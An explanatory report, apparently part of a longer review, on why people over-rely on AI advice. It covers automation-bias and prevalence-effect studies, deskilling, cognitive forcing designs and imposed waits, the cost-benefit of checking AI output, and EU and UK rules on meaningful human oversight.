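*Complexity and Choice* analyzed hundreds of millions of decisions in chess endgames and found that players were more likely to choose an inferior move when that move was hard to evaluate. If the same applies to advice, a poor recommendation with a long technical justification may be harder to reject than one with a simple justification. But the chess players had to find the inferior moves themselves, whereas an AI would show the reader its recommendation.

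Experts still have an advantage over lay readers because they know what is plausible. A pharmacist may notice within a second that a suggested dose is ten times too high, but can't recognise an invented laboratory result if the number is in the normal range. Catching that error means opening the patient's record, and expertise doesn't shorten that step.

The protection expertise gives may therefore depend on the kind of mistake. Suppose an AI makes ten errors. An expert can recognise six at a glance and needs a minute each to check the other four. A novice can recognise two at a glance and catch four more with enough time. Without time pressure, the expert catches all ten and the novice catches six, but when hurried they catch only six and two. The expert does better in both conditions, but time pressure makes each of them miss four more errors. If developers improve the AI by removing its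 most obvious errors, the expert's advantage under time pressure will shrink.

### Skills that fade with use of AI

Expertise can protect people only while they keep it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 19 doctors at four centres in Poland who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The centres introduced an AI system that points out possible growths, but doctors still did some examinations without it.

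Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before they began using AI, and in 22.4% of 648 patients examined without AI in the three months afterwards. The drop of 6.0 percentage points was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the AI's prompts may become less motivated, focused or responsible when they work without it.

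Other things also changed between the two periods the study compared. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. Busier doctors might have hurried or been more tired, which could have lowered detection without any loss of skill. Patients in the second period may also have had fewer adenomas.

The results with AI give some support to these alternatives. After the AI was introduced, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 patients, also lower than the 28.4% they had found earlier without AI, even though trials have generally found that such systems increase detection. A change in patients or workload would explain why detection was lower both with and without AI, although a loss of skill could also affect doctors while they use AI.

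The doctors may have changed their habits rather than lost a skill, because three months is a short time for a skill to fade in people who have done thousands of examinations. Someone who expects a box to appear around each growth might search the screen less actively when no box can appear. That habit could disappear after a few weeks without AI, whereas a lost skill would take longer to rebuild. Budzyń and colleagues didn't follow the doctors through a period without the system, so their data don't show which happened.

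Trainees may face a different problem, because they could start using AI before they have learned to work without it. Chess masters learn patterns by studying positions and finding out whether their moves were good. A trainee who always sees the AI's answer first gets less practice at forming a judgment and then learning whether it was right. If cases also arrive too fast to review afterwards, the trainee may work for years and still develop much less of the fast recognition that protects today's experts.

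## How far do findings from older automation apply to today's AI?

Much of what researchers believe about people and AI comes from older work on control rooms, cockpits and simple decision aids. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, warned that automated plants relied on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation might never acquire. Many AI users now have a job similar to that of a plant operator. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

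### Watching a machine that usually works

Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks they couldn't automate. They also ask the operator to watch the machine, although they installed it because it does the job better. A more reliable machine gives the operator less to see. Bainbridge cites experiments from 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not watch a nearly uneventful display effectively for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't fix this, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

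Bainbridge also argued that if a computer decides faster than a person can and weighs more factors, the person can't check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If an operator has to follow the details, the computer needs to use methods and a speed that a person can follow, even if this is technically inefficient. Operators also need time to prepare before taking over. Manual operators often came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process, whereas someone who has to step in suddenly must act on very little information.

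Bainbridge's paper is a short argument that draws on other people's studies, mostly of process plants and aircraft. Later experiments on complacency, which means checking automation less than its reliability warrants, tested parts of that argument. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* treats complacency and most automation bias as effects of attention. On this account, people usually side with the machine because they have stopped giving the evidence their full attention, not because they have weighed it. They may therefore look straight at a contradiction without noticing it.

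### The first failure

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) tested this with 56 engineering students who supervised a space capsule's simulated life-support system. When something broke, an aid showed 42 of them a diagnosis, and they could check most diagnoses by opening two to four readings. The other 14 had no aid.

The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. On the first 18, students with the aid diagnosed about 100% correctly, compared with 91% for students without it. The researchers had told the students to check every diagnosis, but 18 of the 42 with the aid followed the wrong one (36% to 50%, depending on how much of the repair the aid handled). Only one of the 14 students without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault.

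Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed. They spent no longer on each reading than when the aid was right, while the students who caught the mistake slowed down. This fits the attention account, and it means a log of which documents a person opened can overstate how much they deliberated.

In a second experiment, with 88 students, half saw the aid fail at the start of the session. When it failed at the end, 2 of those 44 (4.5%) followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 (20.5%) who had not seen it fail before. In the cases after the first failure, the early-failure group checked 97.4% of the necessary readings, and the other group checked 92.0%. The early-failure group kept checking even after their trust had recovered, which took about 20 correct diagnoses.

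The comparison of commission errors rests on only 11 people and is just within the usual threshold for significance on an exact test (p = 0.049). The error rate also varies widely. When students met their first failure, they followed the wrong advice in 43% of cases in one experiment and 20.5% in the other, and Manzey and colleagues cite earlier experiments with rates from 21% to 75%. Such variation between similar laboratory tasks gives little reason to expect any one of these figures to hold for a chatbot.

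### How language models differ

The diagnoses in the capsule were short, and students could check them with a few clicks. Even so, they checked less when checking took more work. They completed 97.6% of the necessary steps when two readings were enough, but 91.1% when they also had to intervene in the system to see how it responded. A language model may produce a ten-page memo that takes far longer to verify than to read. Bainbridge describes a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer.

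*Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates when checking an AI draft is worth the time. In its example, checking every line of a financial brief takes 27 minutes, and a missed error wastes 10 hours. Full checking therefore saves time only if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error (27 / 600 minutes). At an error rate of 1%, skipping the check saves 27 minutes per brief and loses an average of 6 to missed errors. The paper's experiment used an AI reviewer, so it isn't evidence about people. Still, a person who stops checking an AI that rarely makes errors may be making a reasonable choice. That choice is harder to defend when the reviewer saves the time but someone else, such as a patient, suffers the consequences of an error.

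There is direct evidence that people avoid the response to an AI that takes more work. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people recruited online were asked to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Those who had to correct any figure they flagged accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to flag them.

Language models also give less feedback about their failures. In the capsule, the warning light stayed red after a wrong repair, so students soon learned that something was wrong. *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, an essay in the Breakthrough Journal, argues that an AI's error often "leaves no obvious trace" and so prompts no review. Someone who accepts a wrong summary may never find out. Because the first-failure effect depends on noticing a failure, chatbot users could encounter dozens of failures without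 it occurring.

When users do notice a failure, they may draw too narrow a lesson from it. The capsule's aid only made diagnoses, so one wrong diagnosis was a reason to doubt the others. A chatbot does many tasks, and a lawyer who catches it inventing a court case might start checking its citations but still trust its summaries.

A language model can answer follow-up questions, but its answers may not give an operator like Bainbridge's a sound line of reasoning to follow, because they come from the same system as the original mistake. If the model has misread a medical record, its explanation may repeat the misreading. Shaw and Nave's participants could ask follow-up questions and still accepted most of the wrong answers they got. The study didn't include a chatbot that refused such questions, so we can't tell from it whether asking them helped.

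### When errors are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists have found this prevalence effect in baggage screening and radiology. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed experiments in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed an average of 51.1% of them. When cancerous cells were more common, students missed a smaller share but raised more false alarms.

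At that rate, seven students deciding by majority vote missed more cancerous cells than a single student did, because a majority vote amplifies whichever answer most people give, and for these cells that answer was often wrong.

Signal detection theory, a standard model of such judgments, shows why even a careful reviewer might miss more. Suppose each output looks more or less suspicious. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but the two kinds overlap, so the reviewer needs a cutoff above which to flag an output. The cutoff that produces the fewest mistakes overall is:

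cutoff = d / 2 + ln((1 − p) / p) / d

Here p is the share of outputs that are wrong, and d is the average difference in suspiciousness between wrong and right outputs, in standard deviations. The scale starts at 0 for the average right output. With an invented value of d = 2, the model gives these results:

| Outputs that are wrong | Wrong outputs missed | Right outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 16% |
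| 40% | 21% | 11% |
| 10% | 54% | 2% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.05% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, and only the cutoff changes. The shares of bad advice in the top two rows roughly match those in Shaw and Nave's study and in the alien task.

Real error rates can be much lower. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research on clinical summaries by language models that found hallucinations (invented content) in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%. At a 1% error rate, a reviewer of 200 outputs a day sees two errors a day on average, and none on about 13% of days. With the cutoff in the bottom row, they catch roughly one error every five days. With the cutoff in the top row, they would catch 1.7 of the two daily errors but also flag about 31 correct outputs every day.

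These figures apply when a missed error and a false alarm are equally bad. If a missed error is ten times worse, the best cutoff at a 1% error rate still leaves 56% of errors undetected.

Laboratory studies therefore probably overstate how well people would catch any given mistake at work, and so understate overreliance. They also exaggerate the total number of bad decisions. In the model, the reviewer lets through 8 wrong outputs per 100 when half of all outputs are wrong, and fewer than one per 100 when 1% are.

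The bias should be smaller if participants don't realise how often the AI is wrong. For example, Shaw and Nave's participants may have relied on what they expected from chatbots in everyday life. Epping and colleagues tested the effect of feedback in a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images. The true share of cancerous cells stayed at 20%, but people missed fewer of them when half of the images used for feedback were cancerous than when 20% were.

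Some older automation research came closer to realistic error rates, since the aid in the first capsule experiment failed once in 19 faults. In the second capsule experiment, rarer failures didn't appear harder to catch. Among students who hadn't seen the aid fail before, 6 of 22 followed a wrong diagnosis that came after five correct ones, and 3 of 22 followed one that came after 20. With so few students, the difference could easily be due to chance.

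It is also unclear how far the prevalence effect applies to text, because most of this evidence involves images. The effect does seem to persist under time pressure. In *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) found that people often missed rare hazards in road scenes that they could see only briefly. Earlier experiments had left this open because people could usually search for as long as they liked, and they gave up sooner when targets were rare, so a fixed deadline might have removed part of the effect.

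Researchers plant so many errors to keep experiments to a practical length. Haduong and Smith showed each participant 12 wrong answers. At an error rate of 1%, a participant would have to review 1,200 answers on average to see that many, which would take 40 hours at two minutes each.

### Long runs of similar trials

Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, asked whether the format of these experiments causes some of the overreliance found in them. Earlier studies gave each participant 20 to 50 similar tasks, which could make people careless. The researchers had 47 people read 50 short biographies and choose the subject's occupation from five options, with an AI's prediction on the screen. The AI was wrong once in every block of five biographies.

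Among people who did all 50 biographies in one sitting, the fitted trend in overreliance rose from about 47% in the first block to about 60% in the last. The time they spent on each biography fell from roughly 24 seconds to 10. They may have grown careless, but practice would also make them faster, and they may have come to trust an AI that was right 80% of the time.

To separate these explanations, the researchers had other participants do the tasks in ten short sessions at least an hour apart. This didn't clearly reduce overreliance, and in one analysis overreliance was higher. But these participants found it annoying to have so many sessions, so splitting up the tasks may not have made them less tiring.

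If long runs of similar trials do increase overreliance, experiments overestimate it for a doctor who consults an AI twice a day. Their estimates may be about right for someone who works through a queue of AI outputs, because that work is also a long run of similar decisions.

Countdown experiments, by contrast, are short. The longest sessions in the alien task lasted 20 minutes, less than the half hour after which attention fails in Bainbridge's account. A countdown is also less flexible than a real backlog. The short sessions make experiments understate the harm of a heavy workload, while the inflexible countdown makes them overstate it, and no one has measured which effect is larger.

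### Professionals and crowd workers

Many of the recent experiments recruited people online who had nothing to lose by being wrong. Professionals are responsible for patients or clients and can lose their licences, so they might check AI output more carefully. Paying crowd workers for accuracy can imitate these stakes, but it had no consistent effect in the emissions task. Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographics did, and people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors.

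Professionals also miss many errors in AI output. In a study by Biro and colleagues, described in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, whether these were false statements or omissions. In another study, reported in BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, AI raised the accuracy of 40 clinicians reading knee scans from 87.2% to 96.4%, but the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias.

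Complacency also appears among professionals. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's account of an experiment in which 181 recruiters judged the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants. According to Mollick, recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a low-quality AI or none.

Accountability itself is harder to test. BrainFacts mentions hiring research in which reminding people that they were responsible for the final decision didn't help, but a reminder is much weaker than the threat of a lawsuit. *Flow-by-Flow* describes a court filing that cited non-existent cases. Neither the lawyer nor the trial court caught them, and the trial court relied on them in an order that an appeals court later threw out. Such cases show that accountable professionals sometimes fail to check, but not how often, because nobody counts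 the filings in which a lawyer caught the made-up citations in time.

### Models that newer ones have replaced

The AI in the biography task was a simple statistical classifier, and several of the chatbot studies used GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. The choice of model matters less in studies like Shaw and Nave's, where participants responded to errors the researchers had planted, than in the city council essays, where the benefit of early access depended on how well the chatbot summarised the documents.

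Models with almost the same accuracy can require different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%.

Researchers can keep results useful by testing people with good, mediocre and bad AI output instead of a single model. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes such a method, Joint Activity Testing. Its developers report that experts often struggle to recognise AI mistakes and recover from them.

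### Which findings carry over

In the table, "direct support" means researchers have observed the effect in people working with recent AI or a realistic imitation of it. "Analogy" means the evidence comes from other tasks in which the same mechanism could operate.

| Finding | Support for applying it to today's AI | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| People follow wrong advice from an aid that is usually right | Direct, including among physicians | The rate varies widely between tasks |
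| People avoid responses that take more effort | Direct, for correcting errors | Beck and colleagues varied the work of correcting an AI, not of checking it |
| People put in less effort when automation is better | Direct but limited | The recruiter result comes from one experiment |
| Unused skills fade | Direct but weak | In the colonoscopy study, workload also changed |
| People look at contradictory evidence without taking it in | Analogy | Chatbot studies rarely test what people remember of the evidence they opened |
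| Seeing one failure makes people check more | Analogy | Users may not notice a language model's failures |
| People miss more errors when errors are rare | Analogy | Most of the evidence comes from images |
| Attention to an uneventful display fails within about half an hour | Analogy | Reading varied text is less monotonous than watching a dial |
| People supervise better when a machine works at a rate they can follow | Untested for language models | Bainbridge argued for it without an experiment |
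| Time pressure increases overreliance when errors are as rare as 1% | Untested | The experiments on hurried people used far more frequent errors |

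## Which changes to pacing help people deliberate, and what do they cost?

Researchers haven't tested Bainbridge's idea of slowing machines to a human pace on language models, but they have tried smaller changes, such as withholding the AI's answer until a person has made their own judgment. Many of these changes are cognitive forcing functions, interface steps that make people think before they can accept advice. The term comes from medicine, where examples include checklists and diagnostic time-outs, in which a doctor stops to reconsider before settling on a diagnosis.

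### Three ways to hold back an answer

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in each, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, but on a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates, so it suggested replacing the wrong ingredient.

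In the ordinary designs, participants immediately saw the AI's suggestion and a short explanation. One version added a note when the AI's confidence was low. In the forcing designs, participants had to click a button to see the suggestion, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds while the screen displayed "AI is processing the image". The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient to remove. The final column is calculated from the other two.

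| Type of help | AI wrong | All meals | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI (same meals) | 49% | 42% | about 40% |
| Immediate suggestion | 8% | 56% | about 72% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 57% | about 67% |

Forcing cut overreliance on wrong suggestions from 64% to 48% (p = 0.003). But people without AI did much better on the meals where the AI was wrong, so forcing undid less than half of the harm from wrong advice. It also didn't improve overall accuracy, perhaps because it made people use the AI less when it was right. That drop, from 72% to 67%, is a rough estimate from averages the researchers adjusted for differences between participants, and they didn't test it.

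People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, against 2.64). They also reported slightly less trust in them and less desire to use them, but those differences could be due to chance. A correlation gives clearer evidence that preference and performance conflict, since people who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when its suggestions were wrong. A company that chooses the design its users prefer could therefore choose one that makes the system's errors harder to catch.

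Buçinca and colleagues also split participants by need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Forcing reduced overreliance from 77% to 57% among those who enjoyed it more and from 50% to 37% among the others, though the second drop could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that forcing mostly helps people who already like to think hard, so it could widen the gap between the two groups.

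Their evidence for this is mixed. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs raised the share of people who still found the right ingredient by similar amounts, from 8% to 29% in the first group and from 9% to 26% in the second. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, they raised accuracy from 2% to 11% in the first group but only from 3% to 6% in the second. The first group also trusted the forcing designs significantly less than the ordinary ones, while the second trusted both equally.

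The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so other studies have to show what each one adds.

### Judgment first

People who make a judgment before seeing the AI's advice can compare the two, and any disagreement gives them a reason to look again. In the alien task, people under time pressure who judged first overrelied on the AI less than those who got advice first, but they took 14 seconds longer per puzzle and scored barely higher. At that rate, 100 cases would take an extra 23 minutes.

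Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, adapted the idea to writing with a chatbot. They gave 24 people eight short writing tasks, each with a different interface. One interface made people draft their own answer before the chatbot replied. People felt more ownership of the result than with an ordinary chatbot, but they remembered what they had written no better. Of the six designs in the study, this one raised frustration the least.

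The AI can also respond to a person's reasoning instead of giving a separate recommendation. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) points out that the usual forcing designs still explain only the machine's choice, which gives people little help in weighing other options. In an investment task, *AI help me think but for myself* found slightly better outcomes when the AI built on people's reasoning. An AI that only made recommendations, however, required less mental effort and gave people more new ideas.

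### Imposed waits

Delaying an AI's answer can give people time to form a hypothesis, and making them wait after they see it can give them time to move away from it. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested a wait after the answer in *Deciding Fast and Slow*. They asked 47 people to predict whether students would pass a class, based on facts such as absences and past failures. After practising on 15 students, participants saw 36 more along with an AI's predictions. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student and couldn't move on early.

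The researchers reversed the AI's correct predictions for eight students. People rejected 48% of these errors when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. They disagreed with the AI's predictions for the other students about 10% of the time in both cases, so the extra time didn't make them more suspicious of the AI in general.

The experiment may be better evidence that short deadlines hurt than that long waits help. A pilot had suggested that 10 seconds was about the minimum for the task and that 25 was enough. Participants given 25 seconds were both allowed and required to take longer than those given 10, so the study can't show whether the requirement mattered.

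A 30-second wait on each of 40 outputs an hour adds up to 20 minutes. Waits may also discourage people. *Worth the Wait* (2026) found that users didn't detectably favour answers that took longer, and that long waits made them less likely to keep asking questions. Chen and Gero considered a long delay before each reply but dropped it because it risked feeling punitive in a conversation of short turns.

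### Advice on request

If people see advice only when they ask for it, they can decide some cases without the AI's answer anchoring their judgment. But asking for advice doesn't make them check it. Shaw and Nave's participants chose when to open the chatbot and still followed most of its wrong answers.

Advice on request also depends on people knowing when they need it. A doctor who is sure of a wrong diagnosis has no reason to ask. If a doctor asks for advice in only half of the cases she would otherwise get wrong, even a perfect AI can correct at most half of her errors.

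### More time where the AI is less sure

Giving people more time on every case wastes time when the AI is right, and may lead them to reject good advice. Rastogi and colleagues therefore proposed dividing a fixed amount of time according to the AI's confidence. Under their assumptions, the best policy gives as little time as possible to cases where the AI is confident and divides the rest among the others. For example, if the average is 17.5 seconds per case and the AI is confident in half of them, giving those cases 10 seconds each leaves 25 seconds for each of the others.

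A second experiment tested this with 479 people and 40 new students. Participants could see three facts about each student that the AI lacked, which gave them a real chance to correct the AI. The table shows participants' accuracy.

| Condition | All students | AI wrong and unsure |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| 17.5 seconds each | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| 10 or 25 seconds at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
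| 25 seconds when the AI was unsure, 10 when it was confident | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Setting the time people had according to the AI's confidence had almost no effect unless they could also see how confident the AI was. When they could, they corrected more of the errors the AI made at low confidence, but overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. The experiment had no group that saw the AI's confidence without the change in timing, so seeing the confidence might alone explain the extra corrections.

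Without that information, people agreed with the AI less often when it was confident (84%, against about 88% with equal or random times). Rastogi and colleagues suggest that people distrusted the AI because they had time to study only its least reliable predictions. Pacing can therefore unintentionally change how accurate people think an AI is.

### Batches and breakpoints

Batching, or collecting outputs and delivering them together, reduces interruptions. If an assistant has a suggestion every ten minutes, delivering them once an hour replaces six interruptions with one, but suggestions wait half an hour on average. If each interruption slows a person for about 15 seconds, as in Altmann and Trafton's work, batching saves only 75 seconds an hour. A better reason to batch is that people lose their place less often.

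A batch also creates a long run of similar decisions, and in the biography task overreliance tended to rise over such a run. Delivering each suggestion at a natural breakpoint avoids this, but the software has to detect those breakpoints. Either method must also let urgent warnings through immediately, so the software has to identify which ones are urgent.

### Workload limits and control by the user

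A workload limit leaves reviewers time to slow down on a hard case. At two minutes per check, a limit of 70% utilisation allows 21 outputs an hour. The overloaded reviewer in the earlier example got 40, so the organisation would need a second reviewer or have to leave 19 outputs an hour unchecked. The 70% figure comes from work on supervising simulated missiles and vehicles, so an organisation reviewing text or code should treat it as a starting point.

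Letting people control their own pace has smaller drawbacks. They can take time from easy cases and spend it on hard ones, as chess grandmasters seem to do. But Gonthier's students showed that people don't always use the time they have. Choosing how long to spend on each case also does little for someone who still has to clear the whole queue by the end of the day.

### Replications and failures

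Cognitive forcing hasn't always worked. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing interventions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They did particularly badly among people low in need for cognition, which fits Buçinca's account of who benefits.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing functions on longer AI output in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before giving feedback, some answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

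People who were asked about assumptions overrelied on the faulty drafts significantly less than those asked about changed steps (p = 0.008), but not significantly less than those who got no questions. The questions didn't significantly increase mental load. Users rated the questions about changed steps as more helpful, although people who got them overrelied the most.

A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, gives the opposite result. In it, people who considered assumptions had lower odds of giving accurate feedback than people who got no questions (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.002). The effect of the tasks also reverses. People judged the faulty drafts less accurately than the sound ones in the raw figures, but more accurately in the adjusted ones. The second analysis may have modelled inaccurate feedback by mistake, which would explain both reversals, but this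 is a guess. Until someone resolves the conflict, the study can't show whether the questions were better than none.

Making advice easy to check can reduce overreliance more than making people work harder to understand it. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments, one on finding the shortest path through a network (264 people) and one on correcting spelling and grammar (210 people). Partial explanations, which left people to work out the rest, reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. *AI Watchdog* cites five other studies in which explanations helped only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. Full explanations probably made checking easy in both the path-finding and proofreading tasks.

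### The case against friction

A pause can delay urgent care for other patients as well as the one in front of the doctor. Suppose a clinician reviews 20 AI alerts an hour and each takes two minutes. In the simple queueing model used earlier, an alert waits an average of 4 minutes before the clinician starts on it. Adding a compulsory 30-second pause to each alert raises utilisation from 0.67 to 0.83 and the average wait to 12.5 minutes. An emergency department might reasonably accept more overreliance on AI to avoid the longer wait.

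Friction can also cancel out the time people save by using AI. In Chen and Gero's study, people finished a short text in 3.15 minutes on average with an ordinary chatbot. One of the friction designs, which required prompts of at least 20 words and limited replies to half the length of the prompt, added 3.41 minutes. All six friction designs took longer on average than writing without AI. People might accept the extra time in order to learn, but few would if they only wanted to get the text written.

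Forcing steps can become routine as well. Some of Chen and Gero's participants found ways around the 20-word minimum within a session of about an hour. One padded prompts with strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies. Buçinca's experiment took about 15 minutes, so it can't show whether forcing still works after months of daily use. Doctors' experience with drug alerts suggests that people may stop thinking at a step they have met hundreds of times.

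### When a check pays for itself

Whether a check is worth its cost depends on how often the AI is wrong, how much an error costs and how much the check improves the chance of catching one. The break-even error rate is:

break-even error rate = cost of a check / (cost of an error × increase in the chance of catching it)

Suppose a check costs $1.50 in reviewer time, an error costs $2,000, and the check raises the chance of catching an error by 30 percentage points. The check pays for itself if the AI is wrong in more than 1.50 / (2,000 × 0.30) = 0.25% of outputs, or one in 400.

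Now suppose the AI is wrong in only 0.2% of outputs, so that 1,000 outputs contain two errors on average. Checking everything loses money. But if software can pick out 100 outputs with an error rate of 1.1%, leaving 0.1% among the other 900, checking only those 100 is worthwhile:

| Policy | Cost of checks | Losses avoided | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check all 1,000 | $1,500 | $1,200 | −$300 |
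| Check the riskiest 100 | $150 | $660 | +$510 |

Checks are justified even when errors are rare if each error is costly. If an error costs $20,000, the break-even error rate falls to 0.025%, and checking all 1,000 outputs is worthwhile again. A bank might therefore check every large transfer but only the suspicious small ones. The calculation has to include losses to customers or patients, or the organisation will check too little.

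The person checking also has to be able to catch the error. In cases where Rastogi's AI was wrong but confident, people working alone were right only 29.8% of the time, compared with 61.8% in cases where it was wrong and unsure. Giving people more time on the confident errors might have achieved little, because most would have made the same mistake themselves.

The objections to friction raise the break-even rate in the same formula. If a check becomes routine and raises the chance of catching an error by only 5 percentage points, the break-even rate rises from 0.25% to 1.5%. If checking instead leads people to reject 1% of correct outputs, at a cost of $50 each, the rate rises from 0.25% to about 0.33%.

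It can also show when a workload limit is worthwhile. If reviewers spend 70% of their time checking and do nothing useful in the rest, each check costs $2.14 instead of $1.50. The limit still pays for itself if checking would raise detection by less than 21 points under a full workload, compared with 30 points under the limit.

### What the law asks

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk AI systems to make effective human oversight possible. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness may not be enough. In Wu's study, developers who knew of problems with AI agents were more likely to approve actions without looking closely.

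Article 14 sets no minimum time for a decision and no maximum caseload, even in its most specific rule. That rule covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. It generally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for uses such as policing and border control.

These duties don't apply yet. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists Article 14 among the duties whose dates the proposal would change. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III,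 such as hiring and credit scoring. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

Under UK data protection law, a decision is "based solely on automated processing" if no one was meaningfully involved in it, according to *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. If such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, the organisation must provide certain safeguards. It can't avoid them by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* says that under the ICO's draft update, human involvement must be active and not tokenistic.

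The ICO published that draft on 31 March 2026, and Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* said the final version should follow later in the year. That day, the ICO also reported on its discussions with more than 30 employers about recruitment software. According to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*, the ICO found that employers often relied solely on the software without effective human oversight.

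### What an organisation should measure

Time per item is the easiest measure. An average can hide a mix of instant approvals and long checks, so an organisation should look at the spread and compare the shortest times with how long it takes to read the material. This comparison can identify items that were approved too quickly to have been checked, but it can't confirm that anyone checked the slower ones.

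An organisation can test whether reviewers catch errors by planting some, as Rastogi and colleagues did by reversing correct predictions. It then measures how often reviewers override the planted errors and how often they override correct outputs. It also needs a reliable way to withdraw any planted errors that reviewers miss, before those errors affect anyone.

Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. In Rastogi's first experiment, a quarter of the AI's unaltered predictions were wrong, but people disagreed with only about 10% of all unaltered predictions. Even if every disagreement was justified, they caught only about 40% of the AI's own errors, compared with 48% to 67% of the planted ones. Planting many errors also tends to make people more watchful. An organisation should therefore plant few errors, base them on mistakes the AI has made, and collect results over a long period,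 because small samples give imprecise estimates. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 74%.

An organisation should also compare accuracy at different workloads, because overall figures can hide the effect of pace. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of planted errors when they get fewer than 20 outputs an hour and 40% when they get more than 35. If half of the planted errors come at each pace, the overall rate is 55%, and a manager who sees only that figure could blame the reviewers' ability for a problem caused by the busy hours.

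Busy hours may also bring harder cases, as when an accident fills an emergency department. Varying the workload at random, within safe limits, would separate the effect of workload from that of case difficulty. Where that isn't possible, experts with plenty of time can re-examine a random sample of decisions from quiet and busy periods. The sample should include outputs that the software rated as low-risk, because the organisation would otherwise miss the errors it had stopped looking for.
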